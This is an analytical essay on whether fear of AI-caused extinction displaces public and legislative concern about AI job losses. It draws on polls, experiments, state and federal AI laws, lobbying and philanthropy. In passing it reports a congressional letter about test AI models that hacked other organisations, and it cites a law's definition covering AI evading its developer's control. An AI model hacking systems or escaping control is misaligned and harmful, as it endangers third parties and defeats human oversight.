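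Pessimism has grown quickly among the young, who depend most on new hiring. Gallup found that the share of 18- to 29-year-olds expecting fewer jobs rose from 62% to 75% in a year. In Quinnipiac's poll, people born between 1997 and 2008 were the most pessimistic generation, at 81%. By contrast, CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) reports that younger people were somewhat less likely than older ones to expect job losses.

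The largest survey comes from Anthropic (2026), which sells AI. In November and December 2025, YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over on its behalf, showing them a list of 20 possible harms. Job loss worried 64% of them and was the most common fear in every state. "Cognitive dependency", or becoming unable to think for oneself, was second at 56%. Anthropic counted everyone who chose at least "somewhat worried", the second point on a five-point scale, so the 64% includes many people who were only mildly worried. Job loss worried 54% of people who used AI at work every day and 70% of people who didn't use AI at all. Daily users may have seen AI's limits for themselves, or people who fear AI may avoid it.

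Fear of job loss was still widespread a month after Jacob Coxon's resignation. KFBK News Radio's *Poll Shows Americans Wary Of AI's Impact On Society* (2026) covers an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll of 2,545 adults, conducted from 9 to 13 October, in which 65% feared that AI could cause significant job losses. The surge of attention to extinction could have reduced that fear a little, but the poll's question differs too much from earlier questions to tell.

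The figures from outside the United States are older. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) draws on a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. Across all five, 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. The paper also cites a European Union survey in which over 60% of Europeans viewed AI and robots at work positively. This may be partly because workers in much of Europe are harder to fire than Americans.

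None of these figures directly measures fear of a permanent underclass or of losing meaning. But people in the five-country project's focus groups often talked about respect and being replaceable, so some of the worry about jobs is probably about more than pay.

### How wording changes the fear of extinction

Estimates of how many people fear extinction vary much more. In a 2023 YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favours tighter rules on AI, 76% of American voters said AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. In a poll by The Argument, an American political magazine, only 27% thought extinction from AI was likely (*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, 2026).

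Three other polls fall between these two. Quinnipiac University asked how concerned people were that future AI could threaten human survival in *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September. Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) covers a Public First poll for Politico, taken a week after Coxon's resignation. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes an October 2025 YouGov survey for Yahoo News.

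| What people agreed with | Poll | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race | AI Policy Institute, 2023 | 76% |
| They are very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | Quinnipiac, September 2026 | 73% |
| There is at least a moderate risk that advanced AI will destroy humanity | Politico/Public First, September 2026 | 63% |
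| AI is somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity | Yahoo News/YouGov, October 2025 | 53% |
| Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | The Argument, May–June 2026 | 27% |

The word "could" explains much of the range. Someone who puts the risk at 1% can truthfully say that AI could end humanity, but not that it is likely to. YouGov's figure is nearly twice The Argument's, however, even though both asked what was likely. The Argument polled only registered voters, and respondents may have taken "destroy humanity" to mean something short of everyone dying. Growing alarm can't explain the gap, because the lower figure is more recent.

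Pollsters and reporters can also get different headlines from the same answers. In the Public First poll, 17% called AI's destruction of humanity "almost certain", 20% called the risk "significant" and 26% called it moderate. A reporter could accurately write that 17%, 37% or 63% of Americans fear extinction, depending on which answers they counted as fear.

Anyone can make either fear look more common by choosing which poll figures to compare. Extinction ranks higher if Quinnipiac's 73% for human survival is set against the 30% of workers who fear for their own jobs, while job loss ranks higher if Gallup's 79% for job losses is set against The Argument's 27% for extinction.

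The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, made a fairer comparison in late September 2026 by asking 2,140 adults about both subjects in the same form. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers on both, according to *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026). Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, brought up *The Terminator* when he spoke to the Associated Press, but said his main concern was job loss, including his own.

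People could rate both goals as important, so this poll can't show which they would choose. "Human control" also covers much more than preventing extinction. In September, when Quinnipiac made people choose between two dangers to humanity, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm and 33% about autonomous AI agents.

Fear of extinction has become more partisan. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about this in 2023. The share has since risen to 61% among liberals and barely changed among conservatives. Anthropic found a much smaller political gap on job loss, which worried 67% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans.

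Most people don't seem to share some sceptics' view that extinction warnings are a sales pitch. In the Public First poll, about half thought AI leaders who issue such warnings believe them, and 26% thought the warnings were marketing. Even so, a month of alarming news hardly changed what people expected from AI in everyday life. In Quinnipiac's polls, 55% said in March that it would do them more harm than good, and 53% said so in September.

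### Why worried people don't make AI a priority

The Argument also asked its 3,008 voters to name their two most important issues, and only 6% included AI. A quarter of all respondents thought extinction from AI was likely but left AI off their list.

By subtraction, about 2% of voters both thought extinction likely and named AI as a top issue, or roughly one in 14 of those who thought extinction likely. About 4% of voters named AI but did not think extinction likely, or roughly one in 18 of the remaining voters. These figures are imprecise because of rounding, but they suggest that believing AI will probably wipe out humanity makes people only slightly more likely, if at all, to treat AI as a priority.

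One explanation is that many people who tell a pollster extinction is likely don't believe it the way they believe prices are rising. In the Yahoo News survey, 53% thought AI was likely to destroy humanity, yet 85% of chatbot users found chatbots at least somewhat helpful. These answers are consistent, since a useful product can be dangerous, but they don't suggest panic.

Lakshya Jain, who directs The Argument's political data, thinks the danger stays theoretical until people see it in their own lives. Voters in the poll opposed banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two that he and his colleagues consider most exposed to AI. He compares public opinion on AI with opinion on abortion. Polls showed that ending the constitutional right to abortion was unpopular, but they didn't show how badly it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme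 Court ended that right in 2022.

Trippenbach and colleagues found that people in the five countries ranked AI as a lesser problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Someone who is afraid of losing a job to AI might well choose unemployment or the economy instead, and a pollster would then record no concern about AI. Someone afraid of extinction from AI has no other obvious option to choose. The 6% therefore probably understates voters' concern about AI and jobs more than it understates their concern about extinction.

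Opinions about remedies are even less firm. David Shor's polling had found that American voters disliked a universal basic income, but voters in The Argument's poll supported either a basic income or a jobs guarantee if AI caused the widespread problems people fear. The magazine's editor, Jerusalem Demsas, pointed out that respondents might have been imagining anything from $15,000 to $50,000 a year.

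### An experiment on distraction

If extinction talk distracts people, those who have just read about it should care less about AI's present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The researchers preregistered each experiment, recording their hypotheses and methods in advance so that they couldn't pick whichever result looked best.

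Each participant was in one of four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short introductory text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read five about present harms such as discrimination and misinformation, and a third read five about AI's benefits. The control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the results.

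Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the February 2024 experiment, 3,000 Americans rated how likely AI was to cause each outcome or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi thought this "capability" question might mix up how probable a harm was with how bad it would be. So in May they asked 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons two separate questions: how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be. In June they put all three questions to 4,800 Americans.

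The table shows how far the extinction headlines moved the average rating. Capability was rated on a five-point scale in February and on both a five-point and a ten-point scale in June. Likelihood and impact were rated on a ten-point scale throughout.

| Rating | February | May | June |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | **+0.28** | – | **+0.25** (five-point), +0.31 (ten-point) |
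| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | **+0.18** | – | +0.12 (five-point), +0.14 (ten-point) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses across the experiments. Even if no headline had any effect, about three or four would pass the usual 5% test by chance, so the researchers applied a stricter test. Only the effects in bold pass it.

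The extinction headlines made people more inclined to think AI could cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't reliably lower any rating of immediate harms, and in February they raised one. People who read them still gave top priority to immediate harms, including bias, misinformation and job losses.

The exception is the 0.42-point fall in May, which narrowly missed the stricter test. In that experiment, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less if they happened, as the critics would predict. The larger June experiment didn't repeat the result. A calculation from its published p-value suggests that a drop of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale is unlikely. But half of the May participants were British, while all of the June participants were American. Each person also rated only one statement of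 each kind in May, but all of them in June. There could still be a small effect among British readers, or among people who consider one statement at a time.

Participants also rated the impact of existential risks about the same as that of immediate ones, which is hard to explain if they were imagining everyone dead. Perhaps a ten-point scale is too short to capture the difference, or perhaps few of them were thinking of literal extinction.

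### What the experiment leaves open

These experiments are the best evidence against the idea that fear of extinction displaces other worries about AI. However, their main results group immediate harms together, so they don't isolate worry about job loss. If people had become less worried about unemployment and more worried about misinformation, the average might not have changed.

A bigger limitation is that the main test compares participants who read about extinction with people who read nothing, so reading about extinction didn't replace reading about anything else. In ordinary life, someone who has time for five headlines and reads five about extinction misses five about other subjects. Researchers could measure that loss by comparing the group that read about extinction with the group that read about immediate harms, because any difference in concern about immediate harms would include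 the effect of what the first group missed.

Participants also read the headlines only once, in the first half of 2024, whereas Coxon's thread set off weeks of coverage. Repeated coverage could gradually make job loss seem less important, or it could make people more worried about AI in every respect.

The experiments also did not involve editors, legislators or donors, who have to turn down one thing to choose another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a 2026 review, accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's result is evidence against the idea that individuals are distracted, but similarly leaves open whether funding, expertise and regulators' attention are diverted. It discusses their work alongside that of Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can obscure harms that researchers have already documented.

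In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes made the cautious claim that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones.

Polls over longer periods are consistent with the experiments. Since 2023 liberals have become much more worried about extinction, and Americans in general have become more likely to expect job losses. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share expecting fewer job opportunities rose from 56% to 70% in the year to March 2026. But AI also got much better over these years, which would make people more worried about both, so concern about jobs might have risen faster without the talk of extinction.

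### Which messages make people want to act

Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to know which warnings would lead people to do something, such as sign a petition or contact a representative. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

They used a method called *maximum difference scaling*. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the messages, chosen at random, and the person picked the most and least compelling. Each message appeared about 3,540 times in total. A simple way to score a message is to subtract its "least compelling" picks from its "most compelling" picks, then divide by the number of times it appeared. For example, a message with 1,200 "most compelling" picks and 500 "least compelling" picks would score (1,200 − 500)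 ÷ 3,540, or about 0.2. This method prevents people from calling every message important, as they can in an ordinary poll.

Messages about jobs scored highest on average, and messages about children also did well. Existential risk ranked last overall and last or second-to-last in most groups, but fourth of six among 18- to 24-year-olds.

Inequality also did poorly, which matters for the underclass argument because a widening gap between rich and poor is what would make the loss of work permanent. People responded strongly to losing work but not to that gap. Inequality did especially well only among 25- to 34-year-olds.

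Trippenbach and colleagues fear extinction themselves and want the public to demand regulation. Two of them work at the Seismic Foundation, which tries to raise public concern about AI. This makes their main result more credible in one way, since they presumably hoped that the warning that had persuaded them would persuade others. But they also wrote the messages, and they argue on psychological grounds that extinction is a poor campaign theme. They say people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and respond less to dangers unlike anything in their own lives.

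Three messages are also a small sample of what someone could say on a theme. One mental health message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real, did so badly that it pulled down the average for the whole theme. Better writing might have helped the extinction messages too.

The test measured which messages people found compelling, not whether they would sign anything in response. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to politics. Many thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. Jobs may therefore be the subject people respond to most, but not the one that gets them to contact a politician.

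Coxon's thread spread widely almost a year after the test, so people evidently don't always turn away from warnings about extinction. Its spread doesn't show whether any readers acted on it. If campaigners follow the paper's advice, many people whose main fear is extinction will spend their time talking about jobs, which is the opposite of crowding out.

### Better tests

The simplest improvement would be to ask the same people the same questions for several years. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* (2026) notes that comparable long-run data on opinions about AI are rare. Two separate polls of 2,000 people each can't reliably detect a change smaller than about three percentage points, and they can't show whose opinion changed. Pew draws its respondents from a standing panel and asked them about jobs in June 2026, before Coxon resigned. If it asked them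 again and added a question about extinction, researchers could see whether the people most afraid of extinction had become less worried about jobs.

Pollsters measuring salience should list "AI taking jobs" and "AI threatening human survival" as separate issues, alongside inflation and health care. They could also ask people to divide 100 points among the issues. An increase for extinction would have displaced concern about jobs if the points came from jobs, but not if they came from another issue, such as immigration.

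A new experiment could give every participant the same number of headlines each day for a month and replace some of those about jobs with headlines about extinction. That would measure the effects of repeated exposure and of the headlines readers miss. A similar experiment could give legislators' staff different sets of briefings and ask them to plan a fixed number of hearings on AI. To find out which warnings lead to action, campaigners could send different emails to randomly chosen groups of voters and count how many in each group contact their representatives.

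## Where laws, money and political effort have gone

American states have passed laws on both catastrophic AI risk and AI at work, while Congress has passed no major law on either. This gives little support to the claim that concern about extinction takes up time legislators would otherwise spend on jobs. Charitable funding is more lopsided, since far more donors focus mainly on AI safety than on AI's effect on work.

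### State laws on catastrophic risk

Three states regulate "frontier" AI, meaning the most powerful models. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and that Illinois's SB 315 starts in 2027. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as focused on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Developers must publish how they manage risks and report serious incidents to the state, but the laws don't limit how capable their models can be.

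The New York law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must register with the state and publish a safety framework. All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, but the public has no right to see the reports. Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Those maximums are 0.2% and 0.6% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, and the leading companies have many times more.

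The law sets the threshold for "catastrophic risk" at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. An AI model must have contributed by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. This definition includes loss of control, but most of the disasters it covers would be far smaller than extinction. Counting the law as an extinction law therefore exaggerates how much legislators have done about extinction.

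Some legislators want to go further. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes a proposal for independent audits by state-licensed auditors and possible limits on the computing power AI companies use.

### State laws on work

In the autumn of 2025, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53, a law on catastrophic risks from AI, and two weeks later vetoed a bill to restrict automated firing. Newsom said the vetoed bill put overly broad requirements on businesses, which suggests he wasn't trading workers' protections for action on catastrophic risk.

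A year later he signed a similar one, SB 947, which bars employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss people. He also signed SB 951, which requires employers to say so in their advance notice if a mass layoff was wholly or substantially caused by AI replacing jobs. Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that the state's union federation sponsored both bills and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed them, citing costs and penalties. On the same day, according to Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), Newsom signed a law that requires gene synthesis companies to check their customers and orders. Many people who worry about AI-assisted pandemics have wanted such a law for years.

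The table shows where the main laws and bills stood in early December 2026.

| Law or bill | Subject | What it does or would do | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | Safety frameworks and incident reports | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Catastrophic risk | The same, plus registration | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Catastrophic risk | Similar to the other two | Takes effect in 2027 |
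| Connecticut Public Act 26-15 | Work | Disclosure of AI's role in hiring and in mass layoffs | In force since October 2026 |
| California SB 951 | Work | Disclosure of AI's role in mass layoffs | Takes effect July 2027 |
| New York AI Labor Information Act | Work | Reports from private employers on how AI affects their workforce | Awaiting the governor's signature in late August |
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act (federal) | Work | Reports to the Department of Labor on AI-related layoffs | Pending in both chambers |
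| AI Workforce PREPARE Act (federal) | Work | Better federal statistics on AI and jobs | Pending |

Legislators have therefore written similar laws for both problems, requiring companies to disclose information. SB 951 provides no money or training to people who lose their jobs to AI.

Disclosure has also worked badly so far. Giella (2026), in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*, reports that no employer cited AI in a New York layoff notice in the year after the state began asking. Narayanan and Kapoor had found one such notice, from Nespresso. Challenger, Gray and Christmas, a firm that tracks layoff announcements, counted 142,393 job cuts nationwide that employers blamed on AI in the first 11 months of 2026. That was 21% of all announced cuts, and more than two and a half times the figure a year earlier. The difference is too large to be explained by New York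 being only one state. Employers may be telling investors one thing and regulators another. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox" without clear guidance on what counts and whether disclosure is mandatory.

Layoff notices also don't record any fall in hiring, which the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act might capture. Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the bill in 2025, and House members introduced their own version in June 2026. Sara Jacobs, a House sponsor, says it would cover changes in hiring and retraining as well as layoffs.

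New York's legislature passed both the RAISE Act, on AI safety, and the AI Labor Information Act, which the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026) calls the first of its kind. California has also legislated on both AI safety and AI's effects on work. So far, states that have acted on one issue seem, if anything, more likely to act on the other, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the two competed for a fixed amount of legislative time. However, this is a very small sample of three or four states, all led by Democrats.

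### Congress

By September 2026, members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills, according to Bullis (2026) in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. Some of the bills concern catastrophe. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* covers a framework for "catastrophic" AI risks from the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee. The White House preferred an agreement that no court can enforce. At the end of September, Donald Trump hosted AI executives and said they had all made a "morally binding" agreement on safety, according to Maxwell (2026) in *Newsom Sticks It to Trump, Signs ‘No Robo Bosses Act’*.

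Congress could also undo some of what the states have done. In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, drafted a bill that would override state AI laws for three years. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group thought the bill did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Depending on its final scope, a law like this could block state rules on catastrophic risk, work, or both.

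There are more bills to help workers than a year earlier, and they are more detailed. A bill from Senator Mark Kelly would tax the AI industry to pay for an "AI Horizon Fund", which would support training, paid work that leads to a credential, and a stronger safety net. Office of Senator Mark Kelly's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026) quotes supporters including the presidents of the Teamsters and the American Federation of Teachers, and Erika McEntarfer, who used to run the Bureau of Labor Statistics. CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026) reports that Senator Ron Wyden proposed a bill in October to extend unemployment benefits to 52 weeks, twice the usual length, when unemployment rises sharply.

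Wyden's bill suits a sudden wave of layoffs. It would do little for a 22-year-old who can't find a first job, because people generally need recent earnings to qualify for unemployment benefits. A drop in hiring of young people also might never raise the national unemployment rate enough to trigger the bill's extra weeks of benefits.

Ordinary politics is a simpler explanation than concern about extinction for why such bills stall. In December 2024, a bipartisan House task force that Obernolte co-chaired published a 250-page report that included recommendations on retraining. Little of it became law, which FOX Business' *Lawmakers debate AI’s impact on white-collar jobs as disruption fears grow* attributes to partisan gridlock and narrow majorities. Obernolte accepts that some workers will need retraining and a safety net, but he thinks AI will create more jobs than it destroys. That view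 gives a legislator less reason to hurry, whatever he thinks about extinction.

### Hearings

Congress has held several hearings on AI and jobs, including a series by a House workforce subcommittee and one in 2026 by a Senate subcommittee on employment. Most of the opening testimony at the Senate hearing, in Rev's *AI Effects on Workforce Hearing*, was about how little anyone knows. Liya Palagashvili, a labour economist at George Mason University, told senators that the reported share of firms using AI had jumped from 10% to 17% when the Census Bureau broadened one survey question. She also said that since early 2024, applications to start businesses that showed no sign of hiring anyone soon had risen 27% in sectors exposed to AI and hardly at all elsewhere, a change that employment figures can miss. Some of these applicants may be using AI to work for themselves, while others may be starting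 businesses because they can't find a job.

She and other witnesses supported the AI Workforce PREPARE Act, which would add questions about AI to federal surveys and let AI developers voluntarily share usage data with statistical agencies. The subcommittee's chair, Republican Jim Banks, and its senior Democrat, John Hickenlooper, both support the bill. Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026) also covers this push for data. Both parties can easily support better statistics because collecting them doesn't commit anyone to a remedy.

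In August 2026, nineteen House Democrats wrote to the Speaker calling for the heads of the largest AI companies to testify under oath (Casar, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026). Most of the letter was about test models at OpenAI and Anthropic that had hacked other organisations, which the members feared might be a sign of much worse to come. They also warned that AI could displace millions of workers, and complained that Congress had "completely failed to respond" to the threats AI poses. The signatories evidently saw job loss as a second reason for the hearing, but the letter shows that the hacking prompted their request, rather than employment figures.

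### What companies propose and what they lobby for

By the spring of 2026, OpenAI had the most radical economic programme of any leading AI company. Its April paper, *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, suggested a 32-hour working week, higher taxes on corporations and capital gains, and a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI companies. It also suggested two measures that would help OpenAI's business: expanding the electricity grid and creating a "right to AI", which would put AI models in schools and libraries.

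Sun found the paper vague about how any of this would work and whether OpenAI would campaign for it. A spokesperson wouldn't name any legislation the company supported, but said it had talked to members of Congress and the Trump administration about contributing to a public wealth fund.

The missing details matter because a useful fund would have to be enormous. Paying 340 million Americans $1,000 each would cost $340 billion a year. A fund that paid out 4% of its value each year would need $8.5 trillion to cover that. A proposal that doesn't say who would contribute this money, or over how many years, mostly states a goal without explaining how to reach it.

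OpenAI once capped investors' and employees' returns at 100 times what they put in, with any excess going to the company's non-profit parent. Someone who invested $10 million could have received at most $1 billion. OpenAI removed the cap in 2025.

Anthropic opened the Anthropic Institute in March 2026, bringing together its teams on economics, AI's effects on society and frontier safety. By the time Sun's essay appeared, Anthropic had neither set out a list of economic policies it supported nor endorsed specific bills. Google had endorsed 15 bills, all on assessing AI's effects on the workforce or on education. Such bills are the cheapest for an AI company to support because they don't tax it.

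Political spending is a better guide to companies' priorities than white papers. Leading the Future is a network of super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts. Its backers include venture capitalists and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* says the network had reported raising more than $75 million and claimed $140 million.

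### The contest over Alex Bores

Leading the Future's targets included Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress. Bores had sponsored the RAISE Act and published a plan to tax AI and pay the money directly to Americans. The network spent over $2 million on advertisements against him. Anthropic gave $20 million to a political group that supported him and other candidates.

Bores saw no need to choose between catastrophic risk and redistribution, and people who wanted action on either had a reason to support him. The main opposition came from the AI industry. Similarly, in California the Chamber of Commerce fought the labour bills. In neither case did the main opposition to a law on one AI danger come from people worried about the other.

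Anthropic's $20 million donation is harder to interpret. The company supported a candidate who wanted to tax its industry, which counts against the view that AI companies back safety laws only to avoid paying for the damage they do. But Anthropic has long supported rules on frontier safety, so it may have backed the candidate for that reason and not because it wanted the tax.

### Who pays for work on each problem

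Donors who care about catastrophic AI risk have an organised field to give to. In 2025 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which Karnofsky co-founded, offered about $40 million in a single call for technical safety research. Marcus thinks the people warning about extinction have attracted perhaps $1 billion in all. Much more may be coming, because Anthropic's staff have, according to Sun, committed billions of dollars in personal donations to non-profits, many of which work to prevent AI catastrophes.

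Foundations have also put money into AI's effects on work, though less of it. In October 2025, ten American foundations announced Humanity AI, a five-year, $500 million programme that has labour and the economy as one of its five subjects. An equal split would give each subject $20 million a year.

These sums are tiny beside what governments already spend. American states pay out more than $30 billion a year in unemployment benefits, over 1,500 times that $20 million. Most of it goes to people whose job loss has nothing to do with AI, but the same offices, records and payment systems would also serve people displaced by AI. No comparable public system exists for containing an AI that has escaped human control. Job loss looks like the neglected problem if only philanthropy is counted, but including public budgets reverses that conclusion.

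Both comparisons leave out what a dollar buys. A donor could fund most of the serious research on how to share income in an automated economy for less than the benefits system costs per day.

### Job loss as a campaign issue

David Shor has tried to get Democrats to campaign on AI and jobs. In February 2026 he spoke at a San Francisco fundraiser for a "six-to-nine-month sprint" to give candidates slogans, advertisements and policies on job displacement. One of the best-performing advertisements his firm tested promised to make corporations and billionaires who profit from AI "pay their fair share". He told the audience that the work would cost less than the industry spends in an hour, which is about $80 million at the $700 billion a year he cited.

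Someone at the event asked whether Democrats risked crying wolf. Shor replied that if 1,000 people in one concentrated industry lost their jobs, it would be "the biggest story of the century". He was probably too confident, since Block's cuts at around the same time were widely reported but soon became one layoff story among many.

Smith, Klaassen and Klonick (2026) write in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that AI was rarely the headline issue in the November midterms, though the result could matter a great deal for the industry. Democrats won both chambers of Congress and will take control in January. Smith, Klaassen and Klonick think this could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. The campaign suggests that candidates did not expect job loss or extinction to decide elections, which fits the low priority voters gave AI in polls.

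Anton Leicht has argued that there is plenty of political demand for action on job loss but few good proposals. This was fair when politicians offered little beyond retraining, but it is less accurate now that Kelly has proposed a tax and a fund, and Wyden has proposed a trigger for longer benefits. Both bills, however, are mainly for people moving from one job to another. Ideas that would still work if there were no other jobs, such as a public wealth fund, still lack detail. Leicht's criticism therefore applies best to this worst case, which is the one the underclass argument is about.

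Legislators who want to reduce the risk of extinction from AI have workable models for transparency laws, and requiring audits would be a modest extension of them. Measures strong enough to stop a dangerous system, such as an enforceable limit on computing power, have much less political support.

### Whether the safety movement needs people worried about jobs

In March 2026, protesters marched on Anthropic's office in San Francisco to demand an end to the AI race. Transformer estimates the crowd at a few dozen to a couple of hundred people, mostly white men, some with signs that few passers-by would have understood. An AI-generated picture of the event showed a dense crowd and a banner reading "SAVE OUR JOBS", a more popular cause than ending the AI race.

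Transformer argues that people who fear extinction have relied too heavily on experts and private meetings, and now need allies who care about jobs, surveillance and children. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First says people feel these things now, which "doesn't mean that they don't believe in Skynet", the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films. He expects Congress to legislate on AI one way or another, and thinks whoever turns up in organised numbers will shape the result. John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, cares most about extinction but thinks campaigners have to take "side roads" to bring people to that issue.

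Many members of the safety movement have long worried about the reverse of the crowding-out claim, that if they campaigned on jobs, the resulting laws would leave out extinction. Leicht shares this worry. He thinks a movement that tried to satisfy everyone would end up with popular but poor policies, such as a ban on new data centres, and would use up its two main assets, which are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation.

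The state laws give Leicht some support. SB 53 and the RAISE Act passed without a mass movement behind them, while California's unions, which naturally ask for what their members need, sponsored bills that contain nothing about catastrophic risk. But the frontier laws that experts obtained are fairly weak, and stronger ones would cost the industry much more. With Leading the Future claiming $140 million, expert credibility may not be enough to pass them. McCoy's argument is therefore more persuasive for audits or a pause than for another transparency law.

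Members of a coalition could also agree on less than they seem to. A worker who wants AI kept out of her office and a researcher who wants training runs stopped might both support a pause. If a bill instead let companies build more powerful models but taxed them to pay displaced workers, the worker might be satisfied, while the researcher would still fear extinction.

### Which form of neglect the record supports

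The record does not support the claim that work on extinction has kept legislators from acting on jobs. States have passed laws on both issues, and Congress has stalled on both. Hearings on AI and work went ahead in the year alarm about extinction peaked. Where there is clear evidence of what blocked a measure, it points to business opposition, cost or partisan deadlock.

The case that a problem has been neglected is strongest for the more extreme version of each one. Legislators have dealt with layoffs more than with a permanent underclass, and with disasters that kill dozens of people more than with extinction. Almost nothing has been done about loss of meaning. No law in the table addresses it, and even proposals for a shorter working week are mostly about sharing out jobs. Private donors probably favour catastrophic risk over job loss, but there is no good evidence that they would otherwise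 have given the money to workers.

Better data could change this assessment. Nobody seems to have published a count of congressional hearings that separates job loss from catastrophic risk, although committee records would make one fairly easy to compile. Grant-makers describe their projects in different ways, so comparing funding would require reading and classifying thousands of grants. AI companies don't report how much they spend on economic research compared with safety research. Federal lobbying reports list the bills a company discussed, but not which side it took or how much it spent on each.

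The most direct test would track how many labour bills individual legislators sponsored before and after they took up catastrophic risk, and compare them with similar colleagues who never did. A fall in only the first group would be evidence that catastrophic risk had crowded out work on labour. Staff diaries would be better evidence than bill counts, because a legislator can sponsor a bill and spend almost no time on it.
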